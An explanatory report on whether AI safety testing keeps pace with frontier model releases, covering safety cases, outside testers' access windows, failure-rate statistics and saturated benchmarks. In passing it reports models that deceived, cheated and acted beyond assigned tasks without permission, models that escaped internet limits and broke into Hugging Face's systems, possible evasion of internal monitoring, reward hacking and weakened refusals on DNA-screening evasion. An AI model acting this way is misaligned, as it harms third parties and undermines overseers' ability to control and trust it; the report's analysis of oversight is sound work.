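# Safety assurance and the pace of AI deployment in industry

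## What safety assurance is and how to tell whether it keeps pace

Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and rail, where one failure can kill many people. Some AI developers have begun to borrow from it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. New versions of these models come out often, and other companies build them into their own products, so it matters whether the evidence can be ready when the models are.

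### The sequence in aircraft software

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides safety assurance into eight steps, which are easiest to follow for a single device, such as an autopilot that holds altitude. Engineers first describe the autopilot's surroundings: the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, the sensors and how often each sensor fails. They then write down its task, which is to keep the aircraft within a set range of a chosen height. Next they look for hazards, circumstances in which the device and its surroundings could together cause harm. One hazard is an uncommanded pitch down, in which the aircraft's nose drops without a command.

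For each hazard, the engineers set a safety requirement, such as a maximum failure rate or a design rule that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. They check that the requirements deal with every hazard, a step called requirements validation, and repeat the process whenever a remedy introduces a new hazard, as a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay does. Next they specify how the software will work, build it, and verify by code review, analysis and testing that it meets the requirements. Finally, they set out the argument that all of this is enough, and a regulator decides whether the aircraft may enter service.

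This process rarely fails at the testing stage. As of late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby knew of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. They trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps before it. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. More testing against the same requirements would probably not have revealed this hazard.

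Safety work also continues after approval. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched down without being commanded to and briefly lost height. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), attributes the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. On 28 November the agency told airlines to replace the affected version, L104, before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that order, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", but says that in the worst case the elevator could move in a way that overloads the aircraft's structure.

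Airlines made the repair quickly. Of about 6,000 aircraft potentially affected, fewer than 100 still needed modification three days after the order (Airbus, 2025). On newer aircraft, the fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to the trade publication ch-aviation (2025). Older aircraft needed new hardware. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching order in the United States. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the labour at three hours for each of the roughly 550 American aircraft that might need the change. Airlines could move this fast because they knew which version each aircraft carried, had a serviceable version to install, and answered to a regulator that could ground the aircraft.

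### Claims, arguments and evidence

The last document in the sequence is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as results from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it might be that the test tasks are easier than a real attack and the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, so a model that fails the tests would also fail to carry out a real attack. If the testers did not try hard, the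 same scores would no longer support the claim.

A claim also needs limits, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds as a separate component called scope. Scope states who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long the case holds. The paper's illustrative sketch requires the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to be below one in ten million per year. It also leaves room for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

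The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. All of them presume the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. Critics object that safety cases can give false comfort because they are so hard to write or review well. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. A finished case is therefore weak evidence that assurance is keeping pace with deployment unless a reviewer had the time and skill to find its faults.

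Testing supplies part of the evidence for assurance, which also requires establishing how much that evidence shows. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what someone measured from the useful conclusion they want to draw. For example, testers may find no way past a system's safeguards in two weeks of attacks, but concluding that users will not find one takes some theory of how the attacks relate to real use. The gap is enormous for the most critical systems, where a tolerable failure rate may be one in a billion hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. No test programme can observe such a rate directly, so engineers also rely on their understanding of how the system works.

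Research on making models safer is also distinct from assurance. A new training method may make a model more likely to refuse to help with a weapon. Assurance means determining whether it did, by how much, and with what certainty. A company could spend heavily on such research and still lack the evidence it needs for its next release.

### Where AI strains the sequence

Engineers write aircraft software to a specification, and can then verify the software against it. There is very little to verify a model against, because developers train it on a huge body of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assurance for such models has to fall back on methods that test the model without looking inside it, such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people attack the model on purpose.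 They say these methods deliver "very low confidence". Their standard is flight control, and a claim about a model that drafts emails needs far less confidence. Where the stakes are high, they prefer to surround the model with guards, which are simpler components that check what the model does and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

The earlier steps are harder to do well for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all its uses in advance. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on where and how the software is used. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so much of the hazard analysis falls to the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system built by someone else in its own products or operations. The deployer knows the use but has little insight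 into the model, while the developer is in the opposite position.

Models also change after approval. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which they describe as frozen after certification. The A320 episode is a partial exception, because an update to software already in service introduced the weakness. But that update had a version number, and airlines could remove it. A company that builds on a model hosted by a supplier may get no notice that the model has changed, and may have no earlier version to return to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of a Google DeepMind safety case, lists weak control over such changes among the ways a case built only on product tests can fail.

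Each change to a system can invalidate earlier safety evidence. A test may no longer resemble real use, or a proof may rest on an assumption about a neighbouring component that has since changed. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) proposes automatically identifying, after every change, which evidence still holds and which must be produced again. Without this, according to the paper, writing software faster only moves the bottleneck to assurance.

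Finally, some abilities become apparent only in use. A model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt, the tools someone connects to it, or further training on new data. Lee and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. This weakness appears only under conditions close to real deployment. They acknowledge that older industries also faced uncertainty, but with AI more of it remains after the point where certification would normally resolve it, so part of the search for hazards has to continue after release.

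### Three measures of pace

The simplest measure is how many days of checking each release receives. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most of the large-scale risks it covers, but does not set this as a fixed minimum. It also includes parallel commitments on staff and computing power, since 20 days are of little use to a team that lacks either.

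Coverage is the share of systems and risks that anyone has checked. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan had tested safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 of them (69%) and had tested 20 (26%) for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). Others may have run similar tests that this record doesn't include. Coverage figures also leave out any risk that nobody has built a test for.

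Capacity compares how much checking people can do with how much is due. It is the only one of the three that shows whether a developer is falling further behind over time, as a hypothetical case can show.

Suppose a developer has a new model ready every 60 days, and a single team checks every model in full, one at a time, taking 90 days for each.

| Release | Ready on day | Check complete on day | Days from ready to checked |
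|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 270 | 150 |
| 4 | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 5 | 240 | 450 | 210 |
| 6 | 300 | 540 | 240 |

By day 360, six releases have created 540 days of work, and the team has completed 360 of them. It has finished four models and not yet started on the fifth. The backlog is 180 days and grows by 30 with every release. If the developer does not hold models back, the team will reach its verdict on the sixth model on the day the tenth is ready, after the seventh, eighth and ninth have already replaced it.

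The developer has to make one of three trade-offs. It can delay releases to one every 90 days. It can hire a second team, which gives it 120 team-days of capacity in each 60-day cycle for 90 team-days of work. Or it can check each release for only 60 days, two thirds of the time needed. With the last option, the backlog no longer appears in the records, so a team that never misses a deadline may still be falling behind.

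Hiring a second team adds capacity but doesn't shorten each check unless the teams can divide the work. If a new model is ready every 60 days and each check takes 90 days, two teams working on alternate releases can keep up without a backlog. But a developer that ships every model the day it is ready would learn the results of each check 30 days after shipping the next model. It could instead hold each model until its check is complete. The public would still get a new model every 60 days, but each would arrive 90 days later than if it had shipped when ready.

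*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, puts the general condition as an inequality:

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

The left side is the usual interval between consequential changes to deployed systems (60 days in the example), and the right side is the time it takes to assess a change and put an adequate response in place (90 days). The paper adds that the inequality alone does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment. The two-team developer that waits, for example, releases no unchecked model even though the inequality holds all year.

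### What counts as keeping pace

A reasonable standard, then, is that a developer keeps pace if it finishes the checking needed for a release's stated use before the release, if someone with the power to refuse the release has read the results by then, and if the backlog of unfinished work does not grow from one release to the next. Later changes count as new work if they affect safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and access route it covers, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. It also proposes occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and continuous automated monitoring of a model's day-to-day behaviour. Under this approach, not every small adjustment would need a 90-day check.

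By the same standard, a developer that gives a release 60 days when it needed 90 has fallen behind, but it has not necessarily shipped an unsafe product. Evidence from an earlier model may carry over. The European code therefore waives outside evaluation for a model when the company foresees no materially different route to harm than with a reference model already judged acceptable, when the new model scores at most negligibly higher on quick tests of ability, and when nothing else suggests a material rise in risk. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. Suppose that three of the six releases in the example were minor updates of this kind and needed 30 days each. The work due would fall from 540 days to 360, which is the most one team can do.

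Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two judgments in every assurance case: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be of that. Cutting a test from 90 days to 60 lowers the confidence without changing the first judgment. A long test aimed at the wrong hazards does little for either. Since a safety case presumes at the start that the system is unsafe, a board or regulator can reasonably refuse a release when there is too little evidence that the system is safe, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

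## How much time testers get before a release

In the weeks before a release, a developer's staff and a few outside organisations test successive versions of a model as engineers change it. The length of the outside tests is the easiest to measure, because evaluators and developers sometimes publish the dates.

### From checkpoint to system card

Testing starts on checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from some point in training. Some of it now happens before the developer's own staff can use the model widely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests, which look at whether a model behaves as its developers intend, that could block internal use of the model. A period of restricted use followed before more staff could run it as a coding agent. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests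 and safeguards.)

Outside evaluators usually work through an API, sending requests to the developer's servers and reading the replies. They may receive several variants of one model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received three variants of GPT-6.2 Astra: one with its biological misuse filters switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and one with the full safeguards meant for the public. The first shows whether the model itself refuses when the filters fail, and the second shows how much it could help without any safeguards.

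SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio gained access to the model on 26 October 2026 and sent its first findings four days later. One serious finding was that the model refused only 2.1% of test requests for help in getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even without the filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November and had a week with them before delivering its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, after four days with the final report, two of them a weekend.

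The developer decides whether to release a model, and sometimes decides not to. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled after internal tests. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report, the model did not follow instructions closely enough, was more deceptive, and acted beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission.

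Developers usually publish the system card with the release, often with a summary of the outside tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, drafted such a summary for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR (2026) approved the final version. A card may also change after release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the following month, once to correct health-benchmark scores from a misconfigured test.

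### Testing periods since GPT-4

Most figures in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research for it, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, so these rows deserve less confidence than those from evaluators' own accounts, such as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Apollo Research is an independent evaluator. To make the periods comparable, the weekday column converts each one to weekdays, counting a week as five days where no dates are available.

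| Model | Release | Outside tester | Stated period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 10 weeks before release, inferred from dates | About 50 | miclchen |
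| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
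| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks (first access 4 November, preliminary report 14 November) | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |
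| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 | SecureBio |

The times in the table fall from months to days, but the early rows describe broad programmes with many participants and the later ones describe single organisations. Comparisons within one organisation are fairer, and their results are mixed. METR had five weekdays for o1-preview in 2024, fifteen for GPT-5 and ten for Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio's time with OpenAI models rose from six weekdays in April 2026 to fifteen in the autumn.

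By contrast, AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank. It had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, which came ten weeks later. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI any access beforehand. AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists AISI among its outside testers.

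Testers have complained that they get too little time. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which retells the story, some OpenAI researchers also thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on nearly final models. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, which fits the complaint, but two or three times as long with o3 and GPT-5. Automation only partly solves the problem, because it speeds up existing tests but helps much less with new abilities that nobody has yet worked out how to test.

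Testers described the same problem in July 2026 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had far less time than before, in certain cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed this to the arrangement being voluntary. Companies choose whether to share an unreleased model, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". This also gives evaluators a reason not to complain publicly about a short test.

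Nobody can establish an industry-wide trend while so many testing periods remain undisclosed. miclchen left out every model without a stated or approximate duration. METR's (2026) account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions of the model and the information that OpenAI provided, but gives no start or end date. These gaps could bias the table in either direction. Developers may be more willing to publish long periods, in which case the typical test would be shorter than the table suggests. Evaluators may also mention the length mainly to explain a shallow result, which would have the opposite effect. Any average also leaves out models that an evaluator never received, such as Mythos 5.1 at AISI.

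### Days of access and days of work

A period of access can contain much less useful testing time than its length suggests. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the days go:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint, and the next day a version that let it read the model's reasoning.
- On 7 November it received a second checkpoint. OpenAI confirmed only on 11 November that this was the final one.
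- On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

The published results date from after the bug notice, except where METR says it used the early checkpoint. METR had only two days between that notice and the preliminary report. It could not finish a fully matched comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's, which matters because a model's performance can depend on the software that runs it. The rest of the two weeks was still somewhat useful because METR used the early checkpoint to study failed attempts and look for broken tasks.

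Testers may have access to a model for longer than their evaluation takes. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. A table could therefore list GPT-5 at 15 weekdays, counting the evaluation, or at 20, counting the access, if that lasted until release day.

Request limits further reduce how much testing can be done in the time available. Testers told Axios that they often share one access point with other organisations, and that it caps how many requests they can send. They soon hit the cap and cannot run large evaluations before the release. The cap also limits how much more testing they could do with an extra week.

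Missing information limits what test results can show. METR asked OpenAI whether it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in ways that would hide the model's abilities, and whether it knew of evidence against METR's findings. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, six days after access began. METR relied on these answers without verifying them.

Late changes can also limit what testers are able to check. AISI tested GPT-5.5 before release but could not confirm that its final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's red-teaming found that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity attempts to get hacking help from it. This is relevant evidence, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards.

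Apollo Research had too little time to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", and it decided not to provide a formal assessment at that stage.

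Declining to give a conclusion was probably more useful than rushing one. Readers of the card at least know that Apollo did not have enough evidence to judge the model, whereas a low rate of bad behaviour on unsuitable tests could have falsely reassured them. But Apollo's decision did not delay the release, because its evaluation was voluntary and it had no veto.

### What 20 business days would allow

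AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also includes the European code's figure of 20 business days, but describes that much time as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", as miclchen quotes it. None of the 2025 or 2026 testing periods in the table reaches 20 weekdays. The longest are 15, and AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and red-teaming, which reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough measure of ability. They usually cannot design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. With longer access, they can do all three and run each test often enough to separate a real effect from chance. This comparison assumes the same number of testers. A bigger team could do some of the work in parallel, but it would still have to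 wait for slow tests or answers from the developer.

Deeper access to a model can reduce the time testers need. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they get steadier results from fewer samples. But some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs set off), are very hard to find from outside, however much documentation testers have.

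Developers have reasons to resist longer tests, since their staff must supervise the outside access, the release may slip, and the model may change so much during testing that the results apply to an obsolete version. The last concern is realistic, as SecureBio received new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days after it started testing. That is a good reason to add a second, shorter test on the final version, but a weaker reason to shorten the first, because much of the work in the first test goes into building tests that can be run again.

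### Releases two or three weeks apart

OpenAI's GPT-6 series shows how short the interval between releases has become. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card on 22 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to those two models on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, the same day SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

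The gaps between these dates are 19, 15, 19 and 22 days, or 13, 11, 13 and 16 weekdays, so none is long enough for a test of 20 business days. Overlapping tests could meet the norm, but with a release about every 13 weekdays, an organisation that spent 20 on each would need about one and a half full teams to keep up. Training may no longer be the main bottleneck in the release cycle. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the first release, puts most of the training of GPT-6.1 at under a week.

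The five dates do not necessarily mark five new frontier models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days apart, enough time for a 20-business-day test with more than six weeks left over. OpenAI documented Sol and Luna in an appendix and Terra in an addendum, and some evidence from Astra may well apply to them. For minor updates, Charnock and colleagues suggest their lightest level of access. Testers would get less information from the developer and no access to the model's internals, but they would still have at least 20 business days.

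The objection is sound when an update is small, but a version number is a poor guide to an update's size. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a minor step from 4.5, yet the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the change deserved at least the number 4.7. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a point release, and OpenAI judged it unfit to launch.

Ability scores can mislead in the same way. SecureBio found no distinct jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a virology test and lower on a molecular biology test. A developer looking only at those scores could have treated it as a minor update and missed the near-total loss of refusals in the first variant. SecureBio needed only four days to report that loss, using a test it had already run on earlier models. So a short testing period can be enough for an update if evaluators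 repeat the earlier safeguard tests as well as the ability tests, and get more time when a result is surprising.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the release date is the wrong deadline for safety testing. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He thinks a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. An incident in July 2026 supports his view. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer outside test just before the public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

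His argument is strongest for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Misuse by customers mostly begins at release, and the safeguards against it may not be final until shortly before then, as with GPT-5.5. Earlier testing would still help with misuse, because evaluators could build their tests in advance and spend the last days testing the final version.

Testing during training requires a different kind of access. METR concluded that ordinary pre-release testing could not establish whether OpenAI's models were learning to evade the company's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside developers, with access similar to that of employees. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

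Two early trials were much smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement.

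## Why newer systems take more work to test

As systems improve, a given number of days of testing produces less evidence. Failures become rarer, so testers need more trials to have a good chance of seeing one. Models can also finish longer tasks, so each trial takes more time.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ uses in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run of that length, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate they cannot reject satisfies

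$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who run 300 trials without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, even if the system never fails.

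Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the rule of three would no longer apply, and the fuller formula that allows for one failure gives about 435 million miles.

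Supporting a stronger claim takes far more driving, as the table shows. The times are for the same 100-car fleet, and the human rates are per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show | Deaths (human rate 1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
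| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about equal to the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A test fleet can therefore produce useful evidence about crashes within months, but not about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

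A bigger fleet helps only while the software stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A fleet of 1,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. If the manufacturer updated the software every month, each version would cover only about 18 million miles. A month without deaths would rule out a death rate above roughly 16 per 100 million miles, fifteen times the human rate.

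Some of the miles driven before an update may still count as evidence. For example, if the update affects only the map display, the earlier miles may still count as evidence about braking. But engineers have to show for every update that the earlier evidence still applies.

For language models, running enough trials is often the easier part of testing. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million would give 100 dangerous answers a day. A program could send it three million short test prompts, as long as another program could judge the answers. But the prompts would also have to resemble real use, and a thousand rewordings of one question are not a thousand independent trials. The rule is least useful for deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps trying until something works.

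### Tasks that take people days

When the system under test is an agent that works for hours, even 300 trials can be expensive. METR measures such agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

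$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half.

A 50% success rate is far below what most safety claims require. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short.

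In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow about tenfold in a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$).

The cost of comparing models with people rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants 100 tasks, has three skilled people attempt each one, and pays them $100 an hour. One-hour tasks would cost $30,000 and 27-hour tasks $810,000. If the trend continued for another year, the evaluator would need 270-hour tasks, which would cost $8.1 million. Each attempt would take a person almost seven working weeks, longer than any outside test since 2024 whose length was published.

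This overstates the cost per model, because an evaluator can collect the human times in advance and reuse them for later models. The evaluator can also save money by estimating the times instead of measuring them. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where Cotra works, relies on estimates more often for its long tasks. METR also has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that took people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

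Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with several different treatments of the human data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This matters more for a safety case than for a forecast, because a safety case has to show that a particular model is below a particular threshold.

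Critics say the horizons exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

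METR accepts part of Naam's objection. Its tasks are self-contained and software can score them, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The objection gives some reason to worry less about what current models can do, but it also means testing is harder, because evaluators who want to measure messy, realistic work need people to read and grade it.

METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows one way to adapt. The test lasted ten business days and used only five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was a set of conceptual arguments. Five demanding tasks can show what a model can do, but they are far too few to measure how often it fails.

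### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored test tasks. It becomes saturated when the best models get nearly every task right. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a slightly better model is hard to distinguish from an equal one.

METR's original collection reached this point in early 2026. Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the collection had too few tasks that the model failed. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analyzed the data. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

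Saturation also weakens safety cases. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack only as long as the model fails the tests. Once it passes them all, the developer needs harder tests or has to rely on safeguards.

Evaluators are building harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November 2026 that covers cybersecurity, biology and nine other fields. The best model scored 12%. But a new benchmark may not stay useful for long. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a benchmark whose longest tasks are ten times the current horizon will be of little use at the frontier after about a year.

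Security tests have a further cost. Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million. When a software maker fixes a flaw and publishes the details, later models may learn about it in training, so the evaluator may have to buy another.

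One AI developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean running a model with hacking skills against other people's systems.

Evaluators told Axios that computing costs are becoming prohibitive too. METR runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. If the computing needed for each run grew in proportion to task length, moving from one-hour to 27-hour tasks would multiply the bill by 27 at constant prices.

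### Models that cheat or recognise a test
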